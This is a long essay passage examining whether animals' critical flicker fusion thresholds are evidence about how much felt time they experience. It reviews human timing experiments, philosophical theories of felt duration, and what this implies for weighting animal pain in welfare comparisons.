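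If the two-and-a-half-second fall felt a third longer while it was happening, then felt duration rose without a matching rise in resolution, so the two can change separately. But Stetson and colleagues favor the explanation that fear makes the brain store richer memories and people later mistake the richness for length. In that case felt duration may not have changed during the fall, so there was no reason for resolution to change either, and the result would not be evidence against a link between them.

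The participants did say that the fall had seemed to take a very long time. But Schukraft points out that the researchers didn't ask whether time had seemed to slow down during it. The participants also knew that the fall was safe. He suggests interviewing skydivers and bungee jumpers to find out how many remember time slowing down, then testing vision in an activity that reliably has this effect.

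Other studies of frightening events have also used estimates of duration. *The mind's clock in sport* (2026), a review, describes a study of first-time skydivers by Campbell and Bryant. Those who felt more fear later gave longer estimates of the jump, and those who felt more excitement gave shorter ones. Other kinds of threat may have a different effect. *Anxiety makes time pass quicker while fear has no effect* (2020) reports that time seemed to pass more quickly when people were anxious about something that might happen later, but not when they felt fear, a response to immediate and certain danger.

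Emotion can also change temporal resolution, though not always in the same direction. Kobayashi and Ichikawa (2023), in *Emotional response evoked by viewing facial expression pictures*, briefly replaced colour photographs of faces with faded versions and measured how long the change had to last before people noticed it. People noticed shorter changes in angry, fearful and joyful faces than in neutral ones, but only when the faces were upright. *Effects of Emotional Facial Expression on the Temporal Resolution of Visual Processing* (Kobayashi and Ichikawa, 2019) found the opposite with a different task, in which people saw a face for half a second and then two brief squares in the same place. After a fearful face, they needed a longer gap between the squares to notice it. If temporal resolution changed with felt duration, fear would have to lengthen experience in one experiment and shorten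 it in the other.

### Unexpected pictures and planned movements

Time can also seem to stretch when there is no danger. When the same picture appears repeatedly, an unexpected picture seems to stay on the screen longer. Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007), in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, used this illusion to ask whether time as a whole slows down, as it does in a slow-motion film, where a police car takes longer to fly off a ramp, its siren drops in pitch and its lights flash more slowly.

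Six people watched series of nine half-second pictures, one different from the rest. The odd picture seemed longer to all six, by about 12 percent on average. In a second experiment, also with six people, a beep at 391 Hz accompanied each ordinary picture. The beep with the odd picture varied between 376 and 407 Hz, and people said whether it was higher or lower than the others. They judged the pitch accurately. If everything had slowed by 12 percent, a 391 Hz beep played with the odd picture would have sounded like one of about 349 Hz, well below the whole range.

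Pariyadath and Eagleman then made the pictures flicker, the ordinary ones at 10 Hz and the odd one at a rate from 6.25 to 25 Hz. People again judged the rate accurately. The researchers concluded that judgments of duration, pitch and flicker depend on separate mechanisms whose results usually agree but can differ.

This experiment tested how fast an obvious flicker looked and did not measure anyone's CFF, the fastest flicker a person can see. The longer duration may also have had little to do with felt time. Pariyadath and Eagleman suggest that the odd picture might seem about as long as it is, while the repeated pictures seem too short because the brain responds less to what it expects. The number 1 seemed longer than the numbers after it in the predictable sequence 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but not when the later numbers were scrambled. It is still uncertain whether expectation explains the illusion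 in general, because *The perceived duration of expected events* (2022) cites research that casts doubt on a general link between predictability and apparent duration.

The best evidence for a link between temporal resolution and felt time comes from people who are about to move. Professional ball players sometimes say that the ball slows down just before they hit it. In *Ready steady slow*, Hagura, Kanai and colleagues (2012) compared what people saw while preparing a quick reaching movement with what they saw when not preparing to reach. During preparation, a visual stimulus seemed to last longer and its flicker looked slower. People also detected more of the letters in a rapid sequence while preparing to reach.

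All of these changes would occur if the mind briefly sped up. Each flicker cycle would feel longer, so the flicker would look slower, and people would have more felt time to catch each letter. This result differs from the one with unexpected pictures, where flicker looked the same, so apparent slowing may have several causes, only some of which affect how fast flicker looks.

But the changes were all visual, and they may reflect faster vision instead of faster experience. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, which covers the same project, suggests that the brain gathers as much information as it can before a movement in case it has to stop or change the movement. That could happen in the visual system alone. Hagura and colleagues connect the changes because they occur in the same short period, but preparing to move also affects attention, which could separately improve letter detection and lengthen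 judged duration. Detecting letters in a rapid series also differs from detecting flicker, so even here nobody has shown that CFF rises.

Other experiments have found that events close to a movement can instead seem shorter than they are. Welchman, a researcher quoted in National Geographic's *Ready steady slow*, suggests that the loss of visual sensitivity around eye movements might reset a person's internal clock and keep it in step with the world. If so, the extra time a person feels before a movement could be offset soon afterwards.

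### Lights that seem to last longer

A flickering light usually seems to last longer than a steady one. Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013), in *How Long Depends on How Fast*, studied this effect in 30 people wearing goggles fitted with small lights. On each trial, they saw two lights in succession and said which had lasted longer. One flickered at about 166 Hz for two seconds and looked steady to everyone. The other flickered at one of eleven rates and varied in duration.

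A two-second light that flickered at 4 Hz seemed to last as long as a steady one of about 2.7 seconds. The effect shrank as the flicker got faster.

| Flicker rate (Hz) | Flashes in two seconds | Overestimate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 8 | 0.66 |
| 15.7 | 31 | 0.50 |
| 31.1 | 62 | 0.35 |
| 41.7 | 83 | 0.19 |
| 55.4 | 111 | −0.02 |
| 165.7 | 331 | −0.22 |

The bottom row is the baseline because it compares the steady-looking light with itself. The duration effect was significant up to 42 Hz, and the group's average flicker threshold was 49 Hz.

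Herbst and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the brain followed flicker at up to 87 Hz on average, well above the rates at which people could see it. Flicker that a person couldn't see had no effect on judged duration, even when it produced a clear response in the brain. At any given rate, people who saw the flicker more often tended to judge the light as longer (r = 0.14), whereas those with stronger brain responses did not.

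Seen flicker lengthened judged duration in this experiment, but the comparison was between two lights as seen by the same person. It doesn't show that someone who can see faster flicker experiences every second as longer. A flycatcher sees flicker that people miss, so a lamp at 100 Hz might seem to it to last longer than a steady lamp, but its high threshold would make no such difference in steady daylight.

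The direction of flicker's effect on judged duration also doesn't support the argument. A higher CFF adds only the fastest visible flicker, which in people has almost no effect on judged duration. Judged duration doesn't increase with the number of flashes either, since eight flashes in two seconds lengthened it more than 62 flashes in the same time.

The effect may reverse for sounds. *Opposite Distortions in Interval Timing Perception for Visual and Auditory Stimuli* (2015) reports that flicker lengthened the judged duration of three-second lights by about 17 percent and one-second lights by about 25 percent, and its title indicates the opposite distortion for sounds. If flicker increased a person's felt time as a whole, we would expect a pulsing sound to do the same.

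Some researchers think a flickering stimulus seems to last longer because of the brain's rhythmic response to the flicker, whether or not the person sees the flicker. In *The Amount of Time Dilation for Visual Flickers* (2018), participants reproduced the length of a stimulus as 1.16 seconds on average when it flickered and 0.95 seconds when it was static. Stronger rhythmic responses went with longer reproductions.

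In *Effect of change saliency and neural entrainment on flicker-induced time dilation*, Li, Ito and Yotsumoto (2020) tried to produce a slow rhythm in the brain without visible flicker. Lights flickering at 55.5 and 62.5 Hz drift in and out of step seven times a second. Each light looks steady, but if the brain combines their signals, some of its activity should follow this beat. Seventeen people judged the combination to last about 4 percent longer than it did. A visible flicker at 6.9 Hz lengthened judged duration by 28 percent. An earlier experiment with ten people and faster lights, at 71.4 and 83.3 Hz, found no effect.

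The 4 percent result is hard to interpret because the scalp recordings showed no extra activity at seven cycles a second. The researchers also chose the rates using thresholds from their earlier experiments, so someone with unusually fast vision might have seen a trace of flicker. This seems unlikely, since all the participants said the lights looked steady, and ten other people couldn't tell the combination from a steady light. If the effect is real, an unseen signal can slightly lengthen judged duration, which makes judged duration a poorer guide to conscious experience.

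*Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation* (Houshmand Chatroudi and Yotsumoto, 2026) reports evidence against the rhythm explanation, at least for stimuli lasting a few seconds. The preregistered study analysed 19 people's judgments of how long images lasted. Each image was shown for 2.5 seconds and either stayed still, brightened twice a second, became recognisable twice a second, or was scrambled and rippled without a regular rhythm. The rippling images seemed roughly 0.4 seconds longer than the still ones, about the same increase as for the rhythmic images, and the strength of a person's rhythmic brain response didn't predict the effect. Houshmand Chatroudi and Yotsumoto suggest that brain areas sensitive to motion may be responsible. If so, a stimulus would seem longer because of what it contains, without any change in the speed of the perceiver's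 mind.

### What duration judgments measure

Most of these experiments measure judged duration. People press a stopwatch, pick the longer of two lights or reproduce an interval, and each task draws on memory and comparison as well as experience. Li and colleagues describe a standard model of these judgments, in which an internal pacemaker gives off pulses and attention controls a switch that lets them through to a counter. The person then compares the count with counts stored in memory. A striking stimulus could increase the count by holding attention, without increasing felt duration. Fear could change a stored count after the event.

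The opposite error is also possible, because felt time could change without affecting the judgment. Suppose someone's experience runs 50 percent faster than usual while she watches a two-second light and then holds down a button to reproduce its length. She feels the light last three seconds and holds the button for three felt seconds, which is two seconds on the clock. Her answer is correct, so the change in felt time can't be detected from it.

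*Individual alpha frequency predicts the sensitivity of time perception* (Morrow, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) shows how this problem affects comparisons between people. The team measured the alpha rhythm and CFF of 55 people and asked them to estimate how long a dot stayed on a screen. People with faster alpha rhythms gave more consistent estimates, but their estimates were not longer on average. They might have been longer if each alpha cycle were one moment of perception, as some researchers have suggested, because people with faster rhythms might then experience more moments.

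The result fits the idea that a faster rhythm gives finer timing without lengthening experience. But the participants had practised with feedback that showed the true duration after each wrong answer. Someone who felt 900 milliseconds pass while the dot was on for 600 would have learned to call that feeling "600", so everyone would end up with similar averages even if their felt time differed.

An experiment that changes the brain after a person has learned an interval avoids this problem. Morrow and colleagues describe one in which people memorised a half-second standard and then received weak electrical brain stimulation. People judged durations as longer when the stimulation was slightly faster than their own alpha rhythm, and as shorter when it was slower. A similar experiment with a one-second standard found no effect. These studies were small, and they measured judged duration, which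 might change even if felt duration does not.

Brain damage can impair timing ability without making the world seem faster. Schukraft cites Marc Wittmann's observation that patients with aphasia, a language disorder, need longer gaps on average to tell which of two stimuli came first. If their experience ran slowly, the world should seem to rush by, but on the whole they don't report this. Rare clinical reports do describe people for whom time seems to speed up. Testing such patients' flicker thresholds during and after an episode would be more informative than another comparison of flashing lights, because researchers would start with a reported change in experience and could check whether the threshold changed with it.

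Some researchers treat CFF as a measure of temporal experience. *Disturbances in time perception in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2026) lists it as an objective measure of time experience, alongside a 20-item questionnaire about people's own sense of time. The article also says that a fly perceives human movements as greatly slowed because its CFF is about 120 Hz. This claim assumes a link between CFF and felt duration that experiments in people have not yet established.

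### Why animal timing cannot settle the matter

Many animals judge intervals well. An experimenter can reward a rat for pressing a lever 30 seconds after a tone starts, and with practice the rat's presses increasingly cluster around the right moment. The rat learns the interval by its own experience of time, whatever the rate of that experience, so its accuracy does not show that 30 seconds feels the same to the rat as to the experimenter.

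Let *s* again be the number of felt seconds an animal lives through per clock second. During training, the 30-second wait lasts 30*s* felt seconds. If the animal times the wait by its own experience, it learns to respond after 30*s* felt seconds, which takes

30*s* / *s* = 30 clock seconds.

The rate *s* cancels out of the animals' response times. An animal with *s* = 2.4 waits for 72 felt seconds and one with *s* = 0.5 waits for 15, but both respond after 30 seconds on the clock. The rate also cancels out of their errors. If each animal is typically off by 10 percent, the first misses by 7.2 felt seconds and the second by 1.5, which is three seconds on the clock for both.

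Greater precision wouldn't reveal the rate either. A bird that could tell 30 seconds from 31 might have a steadier timer than a rat, or pay closer attention, with no difference in how long 30 seconds feels. Its timer might not depend on conscious experience. The same applies to judgments of order. *Animals are not cognitively stuck in time* (Viera and Margolis, 2019) argues that animals can represent at least some temporal relations between the events they perceive, such as which of two came first. An animal can know the order of two events whether the gap feels long or short.

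An animal's timing can reveal a change in speed that happens after training. If a rat has learned the 30-second interval and a drug then speeds up its timer by 20 percent, it should respond after 25 seconds, because its count reaches the learned value early. Stetson and colleagues note that drugs such as cocaine distort interval timing. With further training under the drug, the rat could learn the new count and return to responding at 30 seconds. A flycatcher has had its whole life to make that adjustment, so its timing would look normal even if its experience has always run at more than twice the human rate.

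## What felt duration could consist in

An ordinary second seems neither fast nor slow to a flycatcher. Anyone who claims that it still contains more felt time for the flycatcher than for a human has to explain what the extra time consists of. Philosophers have suggested more thought, more units of experience, more information and more opportunities to act. Whether CFF is evidence about felt time depends on which of these is right.

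### Comparing two minds

In *Subjective Duration*, the philosopher Geoffrey Lee (2013) imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly. A one-second sound feels as long to Slowly as a two-second sound does to Quickly. The same ratio holds for every other duration, so events look half as fast to Slowly as they do to Quickly. Neither misperceives anything, and both can learn to call a one-second interval "a second".

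If Slowly watched a film at normal speed and Quickly watched it at half speed, their experiences could match from beginning to end. Someone could tell the two experiences apart only by comparing them with a clock.

Mogensen would compare such minds by the normal values of the psychological variables that change when time seems to slow down or speed up for one person. Suppose that a person normally has three conscious thoughts a second but twelve during a car crash, and that this is why time seems to slow down. An animal that normally had twelve would then experience as much felt time in an ordinary second as the person does in a second of the crash. Time would not seem slow to the animal, because twelve is normal for it.

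This proposal assumes that felt duration depends on the variable itself and not on how far it departs from normal. Arstila (2012) gives a reason to doubt this in *Time slows down during accidents*, arguing that faster thinking alone would not make time seem slow. A runner who notices that her heart rate is high can't tell from that whether she is running fast or is unfit. Likewise, people need a sense of the normal speed of events before anything can seem slow, and Arstila thinks this sense adapts to prevailing conditions.

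The feeling of slowness may therefore come from changes in speed, just as passengers in a lift feel it speed up and slow down but feel nothing while it moves steadily. On Mogensen's proposal, felt duration is like the lift's speed, which exists whether or not anyone feels it. If felt duration is instead like the sensation of speeding up, an animal that is always fast has no extra felt time.

The proposal also needs reliable reports from people, and some reports of time passing unusually fast or slowly are doubtful. Merino-Rajme (2015), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of someone who is enjoying a party when a friend says it is time to go. Such a person may say the evening flew by. But Wearden and colleagues, whom Mogensen cites, argue that many people who say this only noticed afterwards that more clock time had passed than they thought. Accidents may provide better evidence,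 because survivors describe events that seemed to happen in slow motion.

### Faster thinking

On the cognitivist view, felt duration depends on how fast outside events run relative to one's own thinking. The main evidence is that survivors of life-threatening danger often report faster thoughts as well as slower time. Russell Noyes and Roy Kletti surveyed 85 such people in 1976. Three-quarters said the outside world slowed down, and 68 percent said their thoughts sped up. A jet pilot whose launch went wrong recalled, in about three seconds, more than a dozen actions needed to save the aircraft.

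Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, argues that people perceive only relative durations: how long outside events last compared with one another and with their own stream of thoughts, memories and mental images. Suppose a climber falls for one second and has twelve thoughts in that time instead of her usual three. She perceives only that the fall lasted as long as twelve thoughts. If she assumes her mind ran at its normal speed, she will judge that the fall took four seconds. If she assumes the world ran at its normal speed, she will judge that she was thinking four times as fast.

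This explains why survivors make both claims, often together. Phillips argues that if the climber had only perceived a slowed-down world, her thoughts should have seemed to run at their usual speed. He adds that faster thinking would be useful in a way that an illusion of slowness would not. Thinking faster would give someone a better chance of planning an escape from a sabre-toothed tiger, whereas seeing the tiger run more slowly than it really does would not delay its arrival.

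Arstila has a similar theory and suggests a mechanism. A brain system that releases the chemical messenger norepinephrine responds to important events within 100 to 150 milliseconds and speeds up attention and decisions. He thinks people notice their greater speed indirectly, for example from how quickly they can shift their attention or start a new action.

On either version, CFF has no direct connection to felt duration. Thoughts can speed up while the eyes keep their usual temporal resolution, so the people who fell from the tower in Dallas could have felt time slow down without being able to see faster flicker. Buckley (2014), in *Slow time perception can be learned*, lists four explanations of slowed time: the senses record more data, the brain samples more of the data, the brain processes its samples faster, or memory stores more. Only the first resembles a rise in CFF, and Arstila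 and Phillips reject it.

Arstila also relies on a distinction in human vision between fast, low-level mechanisms, which have limits of around 50 milliseconds, and tasks such as recognising words, which have limits of around 200 milliseconds. Flicker perception belongs with the fast mechanisms. When time seems to slow down in an accident, the change affects perception as a whole, so Arstila sees no reason to expect an improvement in this early stage of vision.

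Finer temporal resolution without faster thinking might make the world seem faster. Arstila compares this effect to an action film whose shots change too quickly to take in, so the viewer feels slow. A person who suddenly acquired a flycatcher's eyes but kept her own speed of thought might find the world hectic.

A cognitivist could still treat CFF as indirect evidence if animals with fast eyes also tend to think fast, but that is premise 3 again. The crows' decision time of about 235 milliseconds is more relevant to this theory than the flycatcher's flicker threshold, although a quick decision need not involve conscious thought.

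Body temperature might also link CFF to felt time. Phillips reports that the physiologist Hudson Hoagland tested his feverish wife and found that events seemed to take longer for her when she was hotter. Later studies have mostly found that people overestimate time when they are warmer, within limits. Warmth also makes people more alert, so Phillips suggests that faster mental activity may explain the effect. Warmth also raises CFF in cold-blooded animals. If it speeds up a lizard's thoughts too, then on the cognitivist view a warm lizard has both a higher CFF and more felt time than a cold one, but its faster vision is not what lengthens its experience.

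Lee objects to Phillips's theory itself, arguing that conscious thought does not on its own produce any experience of duration. A mind could have a rapid stream of thoughts but no mechanism that registers how much thinking has occurred. The theory would then work only for minds that use their thoughts to measure time, and it is uncertain whether birds do.

### Units of experience

CFF is more likely to be relevant on the frame view, which holds that experience comes in discrete units and that felt duration depends on how many there are. Merino-Rajme (2014), in *A Quantum Theory of Felt Duration*, calls these units quanta. Each quantum presents a short stretch of events together, and whatever fills it seems to take one subjective unit of time. The felt duration of a longer event, such as a song, depends on the approximate number of quanta a person has while perceiving it, while that of a very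 brief event, such as a finger snap, depends on how much of a single quantum it seems to take up.

If a person had 10 quanta a second and a flycatcher had 24, ten seconds of birdsong would last 100 quanta for the person and 240 for the bird. Rethink Priorities uses similar language when it estimates that songbirds and honeybees have two to ten times as many "subjective moments" per unit of time as humans. It bases this estimate partly on the temporal resolution of the animals' senses.

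People do not notice their experience arriving in frames, so it is hard to see how they could count them. Mogensen suggests that the number of frames might determine felt duration whether or not anyone is aware of them. A person could notice a change in the frame rate indirectly, because details that normally blur together would become visible. On this view, CFF would be good evidence of felt duration if animals with more frames per second could also see faster flicker.

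Researchers dispute whether experience has frames. In films, a wheel can seem to turn backwards because each frame shows it just short of a full rotation. People sometimes see the same illusion when watching a real spinning disc under constant light, which suggests that vision also takes samples. But Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016), in *Time Slices*, point out that the illusion might instead come from rivalry between two perceptions of the motion.

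Stronger evidence comes from experiments reviewed in *All in Good Time* (Herzog, Drissi-Daoudi and Doerig, 2020). In one that Mogensen describes, people watch a stream of vertical lines, some of which have a small sideways offset. If two offsets in opposite directions occur within 450 milliseconds, they cancel out and have no effect on what people see.

In another version, offsets occur at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The offset at 330 cancels with the one at 0, while the offset at 490 stays separate, even though it comes only 160 milliseconds after the one at 330. This makes sense if the brain processes the lines in separate windows, because a window that opens at 0 and closes at around 450 milliseconds contains the first two offsets but not the third. If the brain continuously combined everything from the previous 450 milliseconds, the offset at 490 should interact with the one at 330.

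Many other postdictive effects span only about 100 to 150 milliseconds. Matthias Michel (2020) finds delays of this length unsurprising, since visual signals take 50 to 60 milliseconds just to reach the visual cortex. A window of 450 milliseconds is much harder to explain as ordinary transmission time.

If these windows are the frames of human experience, CFF does not measure the frame rate. One cycle of flicker at 60 Hz lasts 17 milliseconds, so about 27 cycles fit into a 450-millisecond window. A person would have only about two frames a second but could still see a light flicker at close to 60 Hz. Other proposed units are shorter, but each lasts several flicker cycles.

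| Proposed unit of human experience | Length (milliseconds) | Units per second | Cycles of 60 Hz flicker in one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uexküll's moment | 56 | 18 | 3.3 |
| One cycle of the alpha rhythm | 77–125 | 8–13 | 4.6–7.5 |
| Von Baer's life-moment | 100–167 | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| Window in the offset experiment | 450 | 2.2 | 27 |

The estimates of frames per second in this table vary eightfold, so even researchers who accept that experience comes in frames disagree about how many a person has.

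Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski propose a way for slow frames to contain fast detail. In their account, the brain first analyses a scene unconsciously, almost continuously and with fine timing, and the results all become conscious together once the analysis is complete. A percept (a single conscious perception) then includes a duration much as it includes a colour. The percept of a green line shown for 50 milliseconds carries the labels "green" and "50 milliseconds", but does not itself need to last 50 milliseconds. The percept of a light could carry the label "flickering" in the same way, without a separate percept for each flash.

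Herzog and colleagues draw on an experiment in which two line patterns with opposite offsets appeared one after the other within 60 milliseconds, and people saw a single fused pattern. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head as late as 400 milliseconds after the patterns appeared could still change which offset dominated, so people had presumably not yet consciously perceived the pattern. Yet people can see motion between two stimuli that appear only three milliseconds apart. Herzog and colleagues conclude that how long a percept lasts and how finely vision resolves time are independent questions.

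Their model also creates a problem for Merino-Rajme's theory. If each percept includes a label for duration, an event may feel as long as its label indicates, regardless of how many percepts occur during it. Someone with twice as many percepts, all correctly labelled, might not feel any more time pass.

### Whether CFF could track a frame rate

CFF could still correlate with the frame rate across species without equaling it. An animal with faster nerve cells might both complete its unconscious analysis sooner and see faster flicker. If the length of the window were inversely proportional to CFF, a flycatcher's would last about 185 milliseconds (450 × 60/146), and a macaque's would be about as long as a human's.

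Researchers could check this by training animals to report the direction of an offset and then repeating the experiment with three offsets. A pigeon with 450-millisecond windows would be a clear counterexample. Short windows in a bird would be inconclusive, because its brain might finish sooner by building a simpler picture of the scene.

The human evidence for a correlation is weak. Some researchers think each cycle of the alpha rhythm is one frame, partly because people with slower rhythms are worse at separating events in time. But in Haarlem's small study, the speed of this rhythm was related to how well people detected brief gaps, not to their CFF. The alpha rhythm may not set a frame rate, but if it does, this result suggests CFF is the wrong measure of temporal resolution to use.

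An animal may not have one characteristic frame rate. Herzog and colleagues do not expect percepts to be regular or equally long. They think a percept occurs when the brain settles on an interpretation, which takes longer for complicated scenes. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* presents a computer model of a similar two-stage process, in which the length of each window depends on the sequence of noticeable stimuli in the surroundings. A flycatcher might therefore have one frame rate while it chases an insect and another while it sits on a branch, even though its maximum CFF stays the same.

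White reviewed the evidence for discrete frames in 2018 and found it unpersuasive. If he is right and experience is continuous, there is no frame rate for CFF to track.

### The density of experience

Another idea is that a second feels longer when more information fills it. Tse and colleagues used this idea to explain why unexpected stimuli seem to last longer. In one case, a red disc shown for 800 milliseconds seemed to last as long as the black discs around it, each shown for 1,050 milliseconds. Tse and colleagues suggested that the red disc attracts attention, so people process more information while they see it, and that the rate of processing determines subjective time.

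If they are right, CFF might matter directly, because an animal that can separate more flashes takes in finer detail each second. But Lee lists four quantities that "information" could mean here:

- how improbable the perceived scene is
- how large a representation the brain needs to describe it
- how finely the senses resolve space or time
- how many events the brain detects and uses as cues to passing time

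CFF is mainly evidence about how finely an animal resolves time. A flycatcher could resolve time more finely than a person and still have a much smaller representation of the scene, so which of them has the denser experience might depend on whether we measure timing or the size of the representation.

Lee's main objection is that information may help the brain estimate time without being what felt duration consists in. A ship's crew could likewise estimate how long they had been at sea from how much fuel the engines had burned, but burning more fuel would not make the voyage last longer. Lee concludes that the flow of information is neither necessary nor sufficient for experiencing duration, because a mind could track time with a dedicated internal clock that ignored information, and information could flow through a mind that had no way of tracking time.

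*Time perception without clocks* describes a model that fits Lee's distinction. The researchers showed natural videos to an artificial neural network built to recognise objects and used the number of noticeable changes in its activity to estimate how long each video lasted. Brains may judge time in a similar way. Even if they do, a video with twice as many changes need not involve twice as much felt time.

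Lee makes a partial exception for temporal resolution, because a mind can't have it without perceiving time in some way. But his other examples count against it, including the ear's finer timing. Herzog and colleagues report that people can separate two clicks that are one to three milliseconds apart, but need about 25 milliseconds between two flashes. The sight of a ball bouncing on the floor and the sound it makes seem to belong to the same second, whereas if felt duration rose in proportion to resolution, time would seem to pass at least eight times as slowly in hearing as in sight.

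A defender of the density view could reply that only the total across all the senses counts. Lee's other cases also make this difficult, because time doesn't seem to speed up when you close your eyes, which removes a great deal of information, or when you take off your glasses. And if the total is what matters, the flycatcher's fast vision is only one part of it, so the ratio of the two species' CFFs would be a poor guide to the ratio of their felt time.

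### Opportunities to act

Prosser's theory, published in 2016, is based on the idea that people perceive the world partly in terms of what they can do in it. A gap in traffic, for example, looks long enough to cross or too short. As Mogensen summarises the theory, time seems to pass faster or slower when perception presents different possibilities for action within the same interval. A goalkeeper who sees a shot as leaving time to step, dive or wait would feel the moment as longer than one who sees no time to act.

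The assassin fly shows why such a theory might imply that small, fast animals have more felt time. Mogensen reports that its nervous system takes only six to nine milliseconds to process an image and prepare a response. Human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling to the brain. The fly completes a whole hunt in about a quarter of a second, so it may perceive many opportunities to act in the time a person perceives one or two.

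CFF would be relevant here because an animal can't use an opportunity that it sees too late. But the number of actions available also depends on muscles, weight and surroundings. A heavy animal with fast eyes may see a threat in detail and still be unable to turn in time. A swordfish has a low CFF but can probably do more in a second of pursuit than a human swimmer can. Under this theory, a swordfish might therefore have more felt time than a person, even though a ranking by CFF would put the person higher.

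The theory also has to explain why time may drag when people can do very little, such as when someone is strapped into a scanner. Prosser could count the actions that person would normally be able to perform, but then the felt length of her time in the scanner would depend on actions she does not perceive as available.

### Whether there is a common unit

Even a correct theory of why time seems to slow down for one person might not allow comparisons between species. On the cognitivist view, such comparisons require measuring how much thought occurs per second, and Mogensen points out that nobody has defined a unit of thought. For example, it is not clear whether a chess player who glances at a board and sees a winning move has had one thought or ten.

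This may not matter much among people, whose minds work in similar ways. The more two minds differ, the less reason there is to expect a shared measure. Mogensen compares the problem to asking whether more electric charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. A flycatcher may think mostly about where insects are going, if it thinks at all, while a person may be planning a holiday. Each stream of thought can speed up or slow down relative to its normal pace, even if there is no fact about which one contains more thought.

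Test performance does not provide the missing unit. Phillips warns that a better score on a cognitive test need not mean faster mental activity, because someone who is manic or extremely anxious may think very fast and perform badly. Actions are also hard to count. A flycatcher's turn in the air could be counted as one action or as several dozen wing movements, and that choice could change the comparison with a human by a large factor.

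Frames can be counted, but counting them may not solve the problem. On Merino-Rajme's theory, each frame, or quantum, is one subjective unit long, and Mogensen suggests that it has this length in the same sense that the standard metre bar is one metre long. The analogy works within one kind of mind. But if two countries had standard bars of different lengths and each called its own bar a metre, the bars would still differ in length. Likewise, a flycatcher's frame and a human's could each be one unit long by the standards of its own mind without feeling equally long. And if some animals' experience is continuous, they have no frames to count.

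Felt duration may also be several different things. Mogensen thinks that faster thought could explain why time seems to slow in emergencies, while frames might explain cases where perception becomes finer. Stetson and colleagues concluded from their free-fall experiment that subjective time is "not a single entity" but has components that can change separately. Merino-Rajme argues in *The Fragmentation of Felt Time* that time seems to pass quickly during absorbing activities, such as listening to music, because close attention breaks felt time into fragments.

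If so, one number cannot describe an animal's rate of subjective experience. Compared with a human, a flycatcher might have half as much thought per second, twice as many frames and four times as many opportunities to act. There would be no obvious way to combine these ratios into a single value of *s*, the number of felt seconds per clock second. Choosing the ratio that best matched the bird's CFF would be a mistake.

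Lee doubts that any such total exists. He thinks that each momentary experience can present recent events as longer or shorter, and that people can form an impression afterward of how long a wait lasted. Quickly and Slowly would differ in these respects, but on his view the wait itself has no felt length apart from such impressions. He accepts some odd consequences, including that the impression may change depending on when a person looks back, and that some experiences may leave no impression of their length. If he is right, a flycatcher might perceive an insect's one-second flight as longer than a person would, even though there is no total amount of felt time in the bird's day.

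## What flicker thresholds would imply for animal welfare

Suppose, despite Lee's doubts, that every conscious animal does live through a definite amount of felt time in each clock second. The simplest way to measure how bad a pain is overall is to multiply its intensity by its duration. If the duration that counts is felt duration, then

badness of a pain = intensity × *s* × clock duration,

where *s* is again the number of felt seconds per clock second, with humans at 1. A bird with *s* = 2 that is in pain for ten minutes by the clock goes through twenty felt minutes, so its pain is twice as bad as a person's ten-minute pain of the same intensity. The same multiplier applies to pleasures.

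The intensity of pain is a separate factor, which a flicker test does not measure. An animal could have a high *s* and only mild pains. If its pains were a quarter as intense as a person's and *s* were 2, each clock minute of pain would be half as bad for the animal as for the person.

The rate also differs from the welfare range, which is the distance between the best and worst welfare an individual can have at a given time. A flycatcher with a high *s* would have more felt time in each minute, but its worst moment need not be any worse than a slower bird's. If someone doubled a bird's welfare range because *s* = 2 and then also measured its pain in felt minutes, they would count *s* twice, and the pain would count four times as much instead of twice as much.

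For many practical decisions, the multiplier makes no difference. If one farm reform spares each hen ten hours of pain and another spares her twenty hours of equally intense pain, the second does twice as much good per hen whatever the value of *s*. The multiplier matters when someone has to choose between helping different species, such as hens and fish, or hens and people.

Such comparisons usually rely on clock time. The Welfare Footprint Project's *Animal Welfare Science Must Look at Time* (2023) calls time a universal metric, and the project's Cumulative Pain Framework adds up the time that animals spend in pain. But if felt time varies between species and matters for welfare, an hour of pain is a different amount for a hen than for a hospital patient, even at the same intensity. The framework would still work for comparisons within a species, such as between two ways of housing hens.

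Flicker thresholds also matter for animal welfare in a more direct way, which doesn't depend on how animals experience time. Older fluorescent lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply flicker 100 times a second, and trained hens have thresholds of 90 to 105 Hz, so some hens may see the lights in their shed flickering. If the flicker bothers them, lamps without visible flicker would help.

### Schukraft's probabilities

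Any estimate of *s* from flicker thresholds has to allow for the chance that the thresholds are unrelated to felt time. In his essay for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft multiplied a 0.71 chance that species differ in felt time by a 0.55 chance that CFF correlates with the difference to reach his 39 percent estimate. That estimate applies to flexible animals that rely on sight and live in bright habitats.

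He built up the 0.71 from a judgment about people. He gives a probability of 0.45 that humans sometimes have genuine changes in their experience of time. If they do, he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that species also differ characteristically. If they don't, he still puts that chance at 0.55. Together these give

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71.

In the second product, the first 0.55 is the chance that people never have such changes (1 − 0.45), and the second 0.55 is the chance that species differ anyway. Schukraft gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 33 to 45 percent for the final 39 percent.

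The human evidence has a limited effect on the result. If someone proved that people have genuine changes in felt time, the final figure would rise to 0.9 × 0.55, or about 0.50, and if someone proved that they don't, it would fall to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. An experiment that also showed people's flicker thresholds rising as felt time slowed would have a larger effect, because it would also raise the 0.55 chance that CFF correlates with felt time.

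These probabilities can be turned into a multiplier for the pied flycatcher. The following calculation is only an illustration, and the result is not Schukraft's own figure. The best bird's threshold is 146/60, or about 2.4, times the human one. Suppose there is a 0.39 chance that this ratio applies in full to felt time, and that otherwise the bird has the same felt time as a person. Then the expected multiplier is

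0.39 × 2.43 + 0.61 × 1 ≈ 1.6.

Ten minutes of the bird's pain would count as much as about sixteen minutes of equally intense human pain. If we use the flycatchers' average of 138 Hz and a human threshold of 100 Hz, which is possible with a large, bright target, the multiplier falls to about 1.15.

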